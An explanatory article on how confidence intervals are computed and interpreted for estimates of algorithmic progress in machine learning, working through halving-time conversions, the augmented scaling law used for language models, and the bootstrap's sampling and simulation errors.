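# Confidence intervals for estimated rates of algorithmic progress in machine learning

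## What is being estimated and what an interval says about it

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the fall over time in the computation needed to train an AI system to a fixed level of performance. Better network designs and training methods contribute to it, as does better training data on most ways of counting. Researchers estimate its rate from records of past systems and usually attach a confidence interval, a range meant to show how far off the estimate could be. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. The March 2024 preprint gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which the version published at the NeurIPS conference replaced with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

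The width of these intervals matters because some forecasts of AI depend heavily on the rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modeled whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration with no growth in hardware. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the model's other inputs combined.

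### Compute, loss and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing models. Ho and colleagues use three collections of text as benchmarks: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank. At each step in the text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the whole test, and a lower loss is better. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of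 the loss. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, the score of a model that spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens at every step. Ho and colleagues' main estimate is that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^21 FLOP and gets a loss of 3.0, and a year later another laboratory reaches the same loss with 10^21 FLOP. The annual factor of algorithmic progress is then 3. If the second laboratory had used the full 3 × 10^21 FLOP, it would have trained a better model, one that would have taken 9 × 10^21 FLOP with the previous year's methods. That larger number is the better model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. Ho and colleagues do the same multiplication for 2014 to 2023. The compute that developers used grew about a million-fold, and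 simply extrapolating the estimated rate of algorithmic progress gives another factor of 22,000, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold.

The word "algorithmic" is slightly inaccurate here. Ho and colleagues could not distinguish better data from better use of the same data, so their rate includes both. For this reason, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, now prefers the term "software progress" in the essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The 2024 estimate also covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out gains from later fine-tuning and from prompting techniques. The definition also assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in small and huge training runs, which Ho calls an oversimplification in the same essay.

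### Halving times, annual factors and orders of magnitude

Authors state the same rate in several units. The halving time, T, is the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. It equals the doubling time of effective compute, which is the name that Ho and colleagues mostly use. The annual factor is how many times less compute is needed after one year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The conversions are:

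annual factor = 2^(12 / T)

T = 12 / log₂(annual factor)

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀(annual factor) ≈ 3.61 / T

In the example above, the annual factor is 3, so the halving time is 12 / 1.585, or about 7.6 months. The table does this conversion for the central halving-time estimate of 8 months and for both ends of the two intervals. The last column shows each rate compounded over nine years, roughly the span from 2014 to 2023.

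| Halving time | Annual factor | Compute needed after one year | Orders of magnitude per year | Factor over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64 | 1.6% | 1.81 | 1.8 × 10^16 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 19% | 0.72 | 3.2 million |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 35% | 0.45 | 12,000 |
| 14 months | 1.8 | 55% | 0.26 | 210 |
| 22 months | 1.5 | 69% | 0.16 | 30 |

A short halving time means fast progress, so the low end of an interval in months is the high end in annual factors, and "5 to 14 months" becomes "1.8 to 5.3 times a year". The conversion also stretches the fast end. Going from 22 months to 14 raises the annual factor only from 1.5 to 1.8, while going from 5 months to 2 raises it from 5.3 to 64. An interval that looks fairly even in months can therefore be extremely uneven in annual factors, with nearly all of its length on the fast side. Over nine years, a halving time of 2 months would reduce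 the compute needed by a factor of about 18 quadrillion, and Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be skeptical of the fast end of their range.

These formulas can convert medians and interval endpoints individually, but not averages. For example, the average of 2 months and 22 months is 12 months, or an annual factor of 2, but the annual factors for 2 and 22 months are 64 and 1.5, which average about 33.

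Some sources seem to disagree only because they report the rate in different units. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three statements of the rate: a halving every 8 months, about 4× a year, and about 3× a year. As halving times, these are 8, 6 and 7½ months. Other disagreements remain after conversion. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, analyzes models from 2023 to 2025 and gives one estimate in three units: 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, about 60× a year, and a halving time of 2 months. That halving time is a quarter of the 8 months in the 2024 study.

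### What a confidence interval is

Let θ stand for the true halving time over the period studied, and X for the data. An analyst has a rule that turns any dataset X into a lower end A(X) and an upper end B(X). The rule produces 95% confidence intervals if, for a fixed θ,

P( A(X) ≤ θ ≤ B(X) ) = 0.95

where the probability is taken over all the datasets that could have arisen. In this definition, which follows *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, the true value stays put and the interval is what varies. Once the analyst has put in actual numbers, nothing random is left. The range from 5 to 14 months either contains the true halving time or it doesn't. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain, the 95% refers to how often such intervals would contain the truth if one computed them in very many studies, and only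 if all the assumptions behind them were correct.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. It doesn't follow that a particular interval, once computed, has a 95% chance of containing that value. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this mistaken inference the fundamental confidence fallacy and attributes it to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. Trained people often make this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 55 studies, describes a survey that gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about a confidence interval. About 2% recognized all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference.

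Algorithmic progress poses an extra difficulty because the "very many studies" are imaginary. Language modeling has had one history, and nobody drew its models at random from a larger population. To compute an interval, the analyst has to suppose that a different set of papers of the same general kind could have been published instead. Greenland and colleagues note that in most research it is often unclear which data "might have been observed", and this is certainly true of research on algorithmic progress.

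### Three ranges that resemble it

A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of someone's probability for the true value, which is what many readers take a confidence interval to be. It requires a prior, a distribution of belief about the rate before the data come in. In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a best guess of around 10× a year, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×, or halving times from 12 months down to about 2. These figures are a personal judgment, made after weighing several studies and their faults, and Ho admits that it might change from day to day. Such a judgment can account for defects that no formula captures, but nobody else can rerun it.

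A prediction interval is a range for something not yet observed, such as next year's rate. It must allow for both error in the estimate of the past rate and change in the rate itself, so it should normally be wider than a confidence interval for the past rate. Ho and colleagues say that future progress could be slower than their historical estimate if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, or faster if investment grows. Their interval is for an average over 2012 to 2023, so its confidence level does not apply to the rate in 2027. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even when two independent studies of equal precision measure the same quantity without bias, the second study's estimate falls inside the first study's 95% interval only about 83% of the time.

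Authors sometimes use the label "confidence interval" for a different kind of range. MIRI's analysis ends with an expectation of maybe 20× for the coming year and an "80% confidence interval" of 2× to 200×. This is a prediction interval because it concerns the future, and its 80% comes from the author's judgment of the new data and the existing literature, not from resampling data.

Epoch AI's collection of pre-training estimates, including their error bars, spans around 1.1× to 300× a year, or halving times from about 87 months down to a month and a half. This range can only widen as people add studies, and it mixes estimates that cover different years and measure performance differently. It is good evidence that the estimates depend heavily on method, but it has no confidence level, so it doesn't give the probability that the true rate lies within it.

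### Levels of 80%, 90% and 95%

With the same data, a higher confidence level requires a wider interval, because the rule must succeed more often. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth due to chance alone. If the error in an estimate follows a bell curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors to either side, a 90% interval 1.64 and a 95% interval 1.96, so the 95% interval is about 50% wider than the 80% one.

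Halving times are better modeled on a logarithmic scale. Assuming a normal distribution on that scale, the evidence behind a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months could equally be reported as roughly 5.4 to 12.9 months at 90%, or 6.0 to 11.7 months at 80%. A reader who compared only the widths would think the 80% interval came from better data. Widths are comparable only when the intervals have the same confidence level and units. The 2024 study's published interval of about 2 to 22 months is much wider than the preprint's despite having a lower confidence level, so the difference would be even larger at matching levels.

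### Three sources of error

An estimated halving time can be wrong because of which models happen to be in the data. Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers, and around 231 of them had the loss, publication date, model size and amount of training data needed for the calculation. If a few laboratories had published different models, or reported their sizes more carefully, the estimate would have been somewhat different. This is sampling error, which confidence intervals are designed to measure. Analysts commonly estimate it with the bootstrap, drawing new datasets from the observed one, with replacement, and repeating the calculation on each. Four times as many independent models would cut sampling error roughly in half.

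An interval from a single specification leaves out the disagreement between specifications. A specification is one choice of formula, parameters and data definitions, and the formula that links a model's loss to its size, data and date is a modelling assumption. Ho and colleagues evaluated around 90 specifications. Epoch AI's own summary of the study reports "a wide range of values" across them and substantial uncertainty about which is most appropriate. More data of the same kind may help to choose between specifications, but it need not bring their estimates together, because two formulas can give precise but different halving times.

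Bias shared by all the data is harder to deal with, because resampling or changing the formula may not reveal it. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inconsistency in how researchers test their models. Random inconsistencies add noise, which widens the interval, while inconsistencies that drift in one direction over the years add bias, which shifts the whole interval. Ho and colleagues think the drift is too small to explain a 10% fall in perplexity every year, which seems reasonable, but a small drift can still distort the estimated rate. If the true annual factor is 2.5 (a halving time of 9.1 months) and slightly more favorable testing conditions each year look like a further 1.2-fold saving, the measured factor is 3.0 and the measured halving time is 7.6 months. Every bootstrap sample contains the same drift, so the resampled estimates cluster around 7.6 months,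 and a larger dataset would only reduce their spread around that incorrect value.

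## How a halving time is computed from benchmark records

Newer models usually score better on benchmarks than older ones, but their developers usually also gave them more compute and data. To estimate a halving time, researchers separate the effects of resources and publication date by fitting a formula in which a model's score depends on both. They then calculate how much extra compute would have improved the score as much as a later publication date does.

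### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did this for ImageNet, a benchmark on which a program has to name what a photograph shows. They extended an earlier dataset of 124 models and took at most three from any paper. Most papers don't report training compute, so they estimated it from each network's design, the number of training images and the number of passes through them. Their formula for accuracy, the share of test images a model names correctly on its first guess, is, apart from random noise:

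accuracy = σ(u) × σ(v)

u = α₁ + α_year (Y − 2012) + α_compute ln(compute)

v = β₁ + β_year (Y − 2012) + β_data ln(images)

Here Y is the publication year, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a shortage of either compute or data can keep accuracy low. Compute and the number of images are measured relative to AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet.

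The fitted α₁ is 0.889 and β₁ is 1.783, which gives AlexNet a predicted accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%. Its actual accuracy was about 63%. For a model from a year later with the same compute and images, u is higher by α_year = 0.159 and v by β_year = 0.019, which raises the predicted accuracy to 64%.

Raising u by the same 0.159 with more compute would require ln(compute) to rise by 0.159 / 0.154 = 1.03, since α_compute is 0.154. This means multiplying compute by 2.8. The halving time is therefore ln 2 / 1.03 = 0.67 years, or about 8.1 months. Erdil and Besiroglu report a mean of 8.95 months from refitting the formula to resampled data, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. They also describe the annual gain as about 101%, which is a rate on the logarithmic scale, so it means a factor of about 2.7 a year, not a doubling.

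This 9-month halving time covers only the compute part of the formula. It leaves out any progress in the use of data because the estimate of β_year was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 9-month estimate also depends partly on priors that pull the coefficients toward zero. Erdil and Besiroglu added these priors because about 5% of their resampled datasets otherwise gave unrealistic values for the data coefficients.

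### The language-model records

Ho and colleagues adapted the method to language models, using loss instead of accuracy. They collected published results and tested 25 models themselves. Of the roughly 231 models with enough information for the calculation, 103 are transformers, the design behind nearly all current large language models. Most of the others are recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which transformers replaced.

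The dataset excludes models that look up text while running, compressed models, and models trained on another model's outputs, because size and data probably affect their performance differently. Few of the remaining records date from before 2017. About 80% of the models whose training compute is known used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, so the estimate mostly describes training runs at least 10,000 times smaller than today's largest.

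### The augmented scaling law

The starting point is a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from resources, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to its limited data. N and D need separate terms because a large amount of one can't fully make up for a lack of the other. Ho and colleagues point out that a law based on total compute alone would predict the same loss for a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens as for a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens.

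The 2022 law has no date in it. Ho and colleagues add one by supposing that a newer model performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D (Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Putting N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law in place of N and D gives the augmented scaling law. In the form that Ho and colleagues fit, without E, it is:

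L = exp[a − α_year (Y − Y₀) − α_param ln(N / N₀)] + exp[b − β_year (Y − Y₀) − β_data ln(D / D₀)]

N₀ and D₀ are small reference values from the dataset. The preprint's estimates for WikiText-103 show what each coefficient does:

- α_param = 0.068 and β_data = 0.040 are the scaling exponents. Doubling the parameters shrinks the first term by 4.6%, and doubling the data shrinks the second by 2.7%.
- α_year = 0.004 and β_year = 0.036 are the effects of time. With size and data fixed, the first term shrinks by 0.4% a year and the second by 3.5%.
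- a = 0.913 and b = 0.771 set the sizes of the two terms for a model with N₀ parameters and D₀ tokens in the reference year.

The constants a and b differ between benchmarks because the same model gets a different loss on each. Models typically use a vocabulary of about 10,000 tokens for the Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103, even though the two WikiText benchmarks share their test articles. The estimated b is 0.176 higher for the Penn Treebank than for WikiText-103, which makes the data term 19% larger for an otherwise identical model. The exponents and the yearly coefficients are the same for all three benchmarks, so the law has ten coefficients and gives a single rate of progress.

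Ho and colleagues choose the ten coefficients that minimize the average squared difference between predicted and actual losses, with a penalty in some versions to keep the coefficients small. The law explains about 91% of the variation in loss among models they held out of the fit. It could still be wrong about how much of the improvement in loss came from resources and how much from time. Models got larger in the same years that algorithms got better, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two effects hard to separate.

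### From coefficients to a halving time

Suppose a year passes while N and D stay the same. The exponent in the data term falls by β_year. Extra data would have had the same effect if ln D had risen by β_year / β_data, so this ratio is g_D, the yearly growth rate of effective data. The same reasoning gives g_N for parameters, and dividing ln 2 by each growth rate gives a doubling time:

g_D = β_year / β_data, so T_D = ln 2 × β_data / β_year

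g_N = α_year / α_param, so T_N = ln 2 × α_param / α_year

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them go to making a prediction and four to working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. Training compute C is therefore about 6ND. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the growth rates add:

g_C = g_N + g_D

T_C = ln 2 / g_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

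T_C is the time in which the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 12 months, effective compute would double every 6 months.

Using 6ND for compute is an approximation here, because D should count every token a model processes, but Ho and colleagues define it as the size of the dataset. The two are equal only if the model goes through its data once, and some models in the records went through theirs many times.

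The table shows the growth rates and halving times calculated by applying the formulas to the rounded coefficients in the preprint and the NeurIPS version. The last row gives the medians that Ho and colleagues report for this law.

| | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| α_year | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| α_param | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Growth of effective parameters, g_N | 0.059 | −0.012 |
| β_year | 0.036 | 0.038 |
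| β_data | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Growth of effective data, g_D | 0.900 | 1.267 |
| Growth of effective compute, g_C | 0.959 | 1.255 |
| Halving time from these coefficients | 8.7 months | 6.6 months |
| Reported median halving time | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |

For the preprint, the growth rate is 0.004 / 0.068 + 0.036 / 0.040, or about 0.96 a year, which gives an annual factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, and a halving time of about 8.7 months. The reported 8.4 months needn't match this exactly because it is the median of many halving times, each calculated by refitting the model to resampled data. Coefficients that round to the same three decimals could also give anything from 8.4 to 9.0 months.

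The preprint's headline interval of 5 to 14 months comes from this law. For the headline figures in the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues pooled estimates from several rival specifications. The pooled median is 7.5 months, which the abstract rounds to 8. For the preferred law alone, the median is 6.1 months and the 90% interval is 3.3 to 11.3 months.

### How much comes from the data term

In the preprint's estimates, effective data accounts for 94% of the growth in effective compute. Effective data on its own would double in 9.2 months, while effective parameters would take almost 12 years. In the NeurIPS version, the parameter contribution is slightly negative, and all the progress comes from the data term.

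Neither α_year nor β_year in the preprint differs significantly from zero at the 5% level, so the estimates don't establish that nearly all progress came from better data or better use of data. When Ho and colleagues refit the law to resampled data, a higher value of one usually comes with a lower value of the other, so their combined effect is estimated more precisely than either part. Anson Ho later wrote, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains to the parameter term. He found the overall halving time much more stable. For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu found little sign of progress in the use of data, but their other term contains compute instead of parameters, so their split isn't directly comparable with the one for language models.

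The result is also very sensitive to β_data, because the data term divides by it and it is small. Between the preprint and the NeurIPS version, β_year hardly changed, but β_data fell from 0.040 to 0.030. That alone would raise the growth of effective data from 0.90 to 1.20 a year. Ho and colleagues attribute the changes in their results partly to fixing errors in the dataset.

The discrepancy between β_data and experimental results is much larger. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that experiments with a fixed algorithm give an exponent of about 0.37, roughly nine times the estimate from historical records. Dividing by 0.37 and keeping β_year the same would give a doubling time for effective data of about 85 months. However, fixing the exponent at 0.37 would require refitting β_year, which might rise. Whitfill presents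 the ninefold difference only as a first-pass estimate of the error, because the experiments differ from the records in many ways.

Ho and colleagues offer a different explanation. Most of their models fall in a range of compute where the 2022 law and an earlier one with a much smaller exponent predict similar slopes, so it is hard to distinguish the two laws using the records. This is plausible, but it also means that the records don't determine the divisor precisely. The preprint's 95% interval for β_data runs from 0.023 to 0.062, far below 0.37, so the interval for the halving time doesn't allow for an error of that size.

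### The check with compute-optimal scaling

The formula for T_C adds the two growth rates without asking whether developers divided their compute sensibly between size and data. Ho and colleagues therefore calculate the halving time in another way:

1. For a compute budget C, find the N and D that give the lowest loss while satisfying C = 6ND.
2. Do the same for a budget of 2C and record the new, lower loss.
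3. Return to the original budget and find how much time would have to pass for algorithmic progress alone to reach that lower loss.

In the preprint, this method gives a median halving time of 8.6 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.5 months. The formula gives 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the NeurIPS version, the two methods agree to one decimal place.

They agree because of the algebra. Call the parameter term P and the data term Q. At the best division of compute, a 1% increase in N lowers the loss as much as a 1% increase in D, since otherwise it would pay to move compute from one to the other. This means that α_param P = β_data Q. If m is their common value, a small rise in ln C lowers the loss by m times that rise. Progress lowers the loss at a yearly rate of

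α_year P + β_year Q = m (α_year / α_param + β_year / β_data) = m × g_C

so a year of progress is worth a rise of g_C in ln C, as the simple formula has it. The check confirms the arithmetic, but it can't show whether the augmented scaling law is right.

The 8-month halving time describes a model that balances size and training data. Many models in the records were far from the best balance, because the ratio of parameters to training tokens varies by more than five orders of magnitude. With the preprint's coefficients, a year of progress greatly helps a model that is short of data but does almost nothing for one limited mainly by its size.

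### Leaving out the irreducible loss

Ho and colleagues drop E from their main law because they had trouble getting plausible values for it and because putting it back made little difference to the halving time. With E included, the preprint's median halving time is 8.8 months, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 18.7 months. In the NeurIPS version, the median is 5.4 months with E and 6.1 months without it.

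This check is weaker than it looks. The preprint's estimate of E for WikiText-103 is 0.000, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.250. The true value can't be zero, because a perfect model could then predict every word of a Wikipedia article with certainty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an irreducible loss of 1.9, or a perplexity of about 6.7, for the web text in its experiments, though the right value for WikiText-103 may be different.

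The halving time barely moved because, with E close to zero, the refit law is almost the same as the original. The check shows that the records contain little information about E, but not what the halving time would be with a realistic value of E. Subtracting a constant from every loss would make each remaining improvement proportionally larger, which should raise both the scaling exponents and the yearly coefficients, so their ratio could rise or fall.

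### One rate for all years and sizes

Both studies assume that progress was equally fast in every year. Erdil and Besiroglu made this assumption because they had too few models to estimate a separate efficiency for each year, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant. The law for language models also assumes that the growth rates of effective parameters and data are the same for small and large models.

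Later experiments cast doubt on this second assumption. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and modern transformers of various sizes on the same kind of text. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grows with scale. Developers' compute budgets also grew steadily, by about 4.1 times a year for notable models. A researcher who fits a law with a constant yearly rate could therefore attribute to the passage of time gains that depended on larger budgets. However, Ho and colleagues tried specifications in which the scaling exponents change over time, and found little sign of such changes in their records.

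The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way to reach the scale of 2023. Their result for small training runs needs much less extrapolation. For these runs, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, using their own experiments and other published estimates. If that accounting is complete, the halving time for someone with a small, fixed compute budget was at least 20 months, well above the preprint's interval of 5 to 14 months.

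## Resampling the models and refitting

Ho and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate the sampling error in their halving time. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chinchilla Scaling* that "the bootstrap is to the sample as the sample is to the population". The method uses the variation between resampled datasets to estimate the variation between real ones.

### The algorithm

For a dataset of n models, the steps are:

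1. Draw n models at random, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Refit every coefficient of the law to the models drawn.
3. Calculate the halving time from the new coefficients.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times and sort the halving times.
5. Report the 50th percentile as the central estimate, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

Some models appear several times in a resample and others not at all. In a dataset of n models, the chance that a given model is missing from a resample is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37% when n is large. If a few unusual models strongly affect the estimated halving time, the estimate changes in resamples that omit them, and the interval is wide.

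For a small example, suppose that six models reached the same loss in successive years:

| Model | Year | Training compute (10^18 FLOP) | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2018 | 64 | 6 |
| B | 2019 | 32 | 5 |
| C | 2020 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 2021 | 16 | 4 |
| E | 2022 | 2 | 1 |
| F | 2023 | 2 | 1 |

Because the loss is the same, a straight line through the logarithms is enough, and the example needs no scaling exponents. The best-fitting line falls by 1.03 a year, so compute halves 1.03 times a year and the halving time is 12 / 1.03 = 11.7 months. Five resamples might be:

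| Models drawn | Slope of the line | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C, D, F, F | −0.96 | 12.5 months |
| B, C, C, E, E, F | −1.00 | 12.0 months |
| A, A, B, C, E, E | −1.27 | 9.5 months |
| B, C, C, D, D, F | −0.79 | 15.3 months |
| B, B, D, D, E, F | −1.06 | 11.3 months |

The median is 12.0 months. Five values are too few to estimate a 2.5th percentile, but with 1,000 resamples it would be roughly the 25th-smallest value. Very small datasets also produce some useless resamples. One in 7,776 consists of a single model drawn six times, which gives no slope, and a resample containing only C and D gives a negative halving time.

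### The preprint's interval and its 100 resamples

In the preprint, Ho and colleagues refit all ten coefficients of the preferred law in each resample. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (median 8.4) therefore includes uncertainty about both the scaling exponents and the effects of time.

This interval, like most of the others in the preprint, comes from 100 resamples. The 2.5th percentile of 100 values is roughly the third-smallest, so about three refits determine each end of the interval. Another 100 resamples of the same data would give slightly different ends. The third-smallest of 100 values has a 95% chance of falling between the 0.6th and 7th percentiles of the distribution that unlimited resamples would produce.

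The table gives this simulation error in months. The calculation treats the full distribution as normal on a logarithmic scale, with its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles at exactly 4.5 and 14.3 months. Each range has a 95% chance of containing the reported endpoint.

| Resamples | Percentile at the lower end | Reported lower end | Reported upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 to 7.0 | 3.8 to 5.2 months | 12.4 to 16.8 months |
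| 1,000 | 1.6 to 3.6 | 4.3 to 4.7 months | 13.7 to 15.1 months |
| 10,000 | 2.2 to 2.8 | 4.4 to 4.6 months | 14.1 to 14.5 months |

With 100 resamples, the headline interval could therefore have been 4 to 17 months or 5 to 12 months with the same data and scaling law.

The intervals in the published version also depend heavily on a few refits. For their preferred law, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months and, in a footnote, a 95% interval of 2.4 to 14.8 months. On a logarithmic scale, the 95% interval is 48% wider than the 90% interval, but would be only 19% wider if the distribution were normal. The bootstrap distribution may have long tails, or two or three of the 100 refits at each end may have been extreme by chance. A table in the same paper gives the lower end of the 95% interval as 2.6 months, with the same median and upper end, possibly because of a second set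 of resamples or a copying error.

*Chinchilla Scaling* used 4,000 resamples. It appeared a month after the language-model study's preprint and shares two authors with it, Besiroglu and Erdil. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), a comparison of document retrieval methods, uses 10,000. *Reconstruction* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for recovering research ideas, reports that textbooks usually advise about 1,000 resamples for percentile intervals and that analysts often use around 2,000. A standard error needs far fewer because it draws on every resample, not just those in the tails. Refitting ten coefficients to about 200 models should take little compute, so simulation error is the easiest problem to fix in the preprint's interval.

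### Other ways to resample

The algorithm above draws whole data points, so each model keeps its own size, data, date and loss. It allows some losses to be noisier than others, but it assumes that the models are independent draws from one population. Models from the same paper are not independent, which is a reason to resample whole papers instead.

Another method resamples the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted losses. The analyst keeps every model's size, data and date, adds a randomly drawn residual to each predicted loss, and refits the law to these artificial losses. Every resample contains all the early models, which is useful because few records date from before 2017. However, this method assumes that the law is correct and that the errors are equally variable for all models. *Distributional Consistency of Lasso by Perturbation Bootstrap* (Das and Lahiri, 2017)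 proves that residual resampling generally gives the wrong distribution for one kind of penalized regression when some data points are noisier than others. Such unequal noise is likely in these records, which combine three benchmarks, many laboratories and a decade of changing test methods.

A parametric bootstrap draws the errors from an assumed distribution, such as a normal one. It works well if the assumption is right. If the data include a few models whose losses are far from the prediction, a normal distribution will rarely produce errors that large, and the interval may be too narrow.

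Das and Lahiri propose a perturbation bootstrap, which keeps every data point but gives each a random weight. Like resampling whole data points, it lets the noise differ between points, and it works whether the analyst treats the models' sizes and dates as fixed or random. But it assumes independent errors, so it does not solve the problem of related models.

With any of these methods, the analyst must still turn the sorted halving times into an interval. Reading off the percentiles is simple, but Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that the resulting interval "badly under-covers in small samples", meaning that it contains the true value less often than its stated level. A bias-corrected interval adjusts the percentiles first. Let p be the share of resampled halving times below the estimate from the original data, and Φ(z) the share of a standard normal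 distribution below z. Then:

z₀ = Φ⁻¹(p)

lower percentile = Φ(2z₀ − 1.96)

upper percentile = Φ(2z₀ + 1.96)

If p is 50%, z₀ is zero and the percentiles are the usual 2.5th and 97.5th. The preprint's coefficients imply a halving time of about 8.7 months, slightly above the bootstrap median of 8.4, so p is probably a little over 50%. If p were 55%, the correction would use the 4.4th and 98.6th percentiles, moving both ends of the interval toward slower progress. The correction assumes that some change of scale would make the estimate normally distributed, with constant spread and constant bias. A common refinement lets the spread vary with the true value. Both versions need many resamples, because the 98.6th percentile of only 100 values depends on the largest one or two.

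### Coefficients at exactly zero

The penalty that Ho and colleagues use in fitting the law is an L1 penalty, a constant δ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. It sets some coefficients to exactly zero. To see why, suppose that the best value of a single coefficient w without a penalty is ŵ, and that h measures how quickly the fit gets worse away from ŵ. The penalized fit minimizes:

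h(w − ŵ)² + δ|w|

The solution is ŵ moved toward zero by δ / 2h, or exactly zero if ŵ is closer to zero than that.

They tried six values of δ from 0 to 0.02 and compared them by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its loss from the others. For the preferred law in the preprint, 0.0025 gave the lowest prediction error. The published version still gives 0.0025 as the preferred law's value, although it has the highest error of the six in the corrected data. The errors differ by less than 4%, so the data provide little basis for choosing a penalty. An interval that holds δ fixed leaves out this uncertainty.

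The penalty also biases the halving time. Shrinking a yearly coefficient makes progress look slower, while shrinking a scaling exponent makes it look faster, so the net bias could be in either direction. Because every refit includes the same penalty, the spread of the resampled estimates doesn't reflect this bias.

Several coefficients in the preprint have an estimate or an interval end of 0.000. One is a, the constant that sets the size of the parameter term, which has an estimate of 0.913 and a 95% interval of 0.000 to 1.208. The constant b for the data term is 0.771, with an interval of 0.233 to 1.293. For the smallest reference model on WikiText-103, the law predicts a loss of e^0.913 + e^0.771, or about 4.65. If a were zero, b would have to be 1.30 to give the same loss, which is very close to the upper end of its interval. If b were 0.233, the lower end of its interval, a would have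 to be 1.22, also very close to its upper end. The records seem to determine the sum of the two terms well, but not how it divides between them.

The zeros suggest that the penalty covers these constants. If it does, it favors the uneven division, because the absolute values of a and b add up to 1.68 at the estimates but only 1.30 when a is zero. Some resamples may therefore switch from a fairly even division to one where a is zero.

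The division may affect the halving time considerably. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues also fit a version of the law with an extra factor for transformers. In that version, a is 0.506 and b is 1.103. These give nearly the same total, 4.67, but the coefficients imply a halving time of about 5.7 months instead of 8.7. The transformer factor on its own should lengthen the halving time, because it leaves less progress for the publication date to explain.

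Resampling can be unreliable when the true value of a coefficient is zero or lies on the boundary of its allowed range. For example, if the true value is zero and the fitting rule replaces negative estimates with zero, the estimate would be exactly zero in half of many real datasets. But if one dataset's unrestricted estimate is one standard error above zero, its resampled estimates center on that value before negative ones are replaced, so only 16% of them become zero. For a dataset one standard error below zero, the share is 84%. More data makes the standard error smaller but doesn't change these percentages, so the bootstrap doesn't converge on the correct 50%.

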